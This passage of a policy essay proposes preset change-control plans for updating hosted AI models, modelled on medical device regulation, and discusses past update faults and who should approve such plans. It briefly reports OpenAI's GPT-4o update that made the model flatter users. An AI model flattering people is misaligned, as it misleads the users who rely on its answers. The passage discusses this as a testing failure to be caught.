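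A plan for a hosted model might look like this:

| Update | Condition for release under the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded system prompt | No material loss on a broad set of tasks and safety tests | Instructions that loosen a safeguard |
| Cheaper way of running the same weights | Results match the fully tested version within set limits | A larger computing budget |
| Small round of further training | No material change in dangerous capabilities, refusals or listed behaviours | New kinds of data or reward |
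| Repair of a tool | Same permissions and no new failures | Access to new systems or longer unsupervised work |

For every row, the provider would compare the update with the last fully assessed version, and would set the number of trials and the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results. Setting these in advance is probably the most valuable practice to borrow from medicine, because a company that has already built an update has strong reasons to accept a disappointing result.

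Such a plan might have prevented some past faults. A preset limit on loss of quality could have forced Anthropic to keep Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 or explain why it was changing the limit. A broad enough test might have stopped the April prompt change, but it would probably have missed the bug in idle sessions.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is a more difficult case. It would have passed under a plan based only on the company's existing tests. A plan that excluded new kinds of reward would have required a full assessment, but the assessment would have helped only if OpenAI had looked for flattery or given more weight to its testers' doubts.

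Change plans are also limited to changes that the provider makes. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought that monitoring or local management should handle shifts in a device's surroundings. The same would have to apply when an outsider publishes a better scaffold for a model. A plan can cover a customer's fine-tuning only if the provider runs the fine-tuning service and tests the result.

The largest difference from medicine is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a medical product's plan before the product goes on sale, and in Britain an Approved Body would do so. Providers of general-purpose models mostly write their own criteria for re-testing, so they could make their plans too lenient. In Europe, a provider could include its plan in the safety framework that the Code of Practice already requires, where the AI Office could read it and object to weak thresholds.
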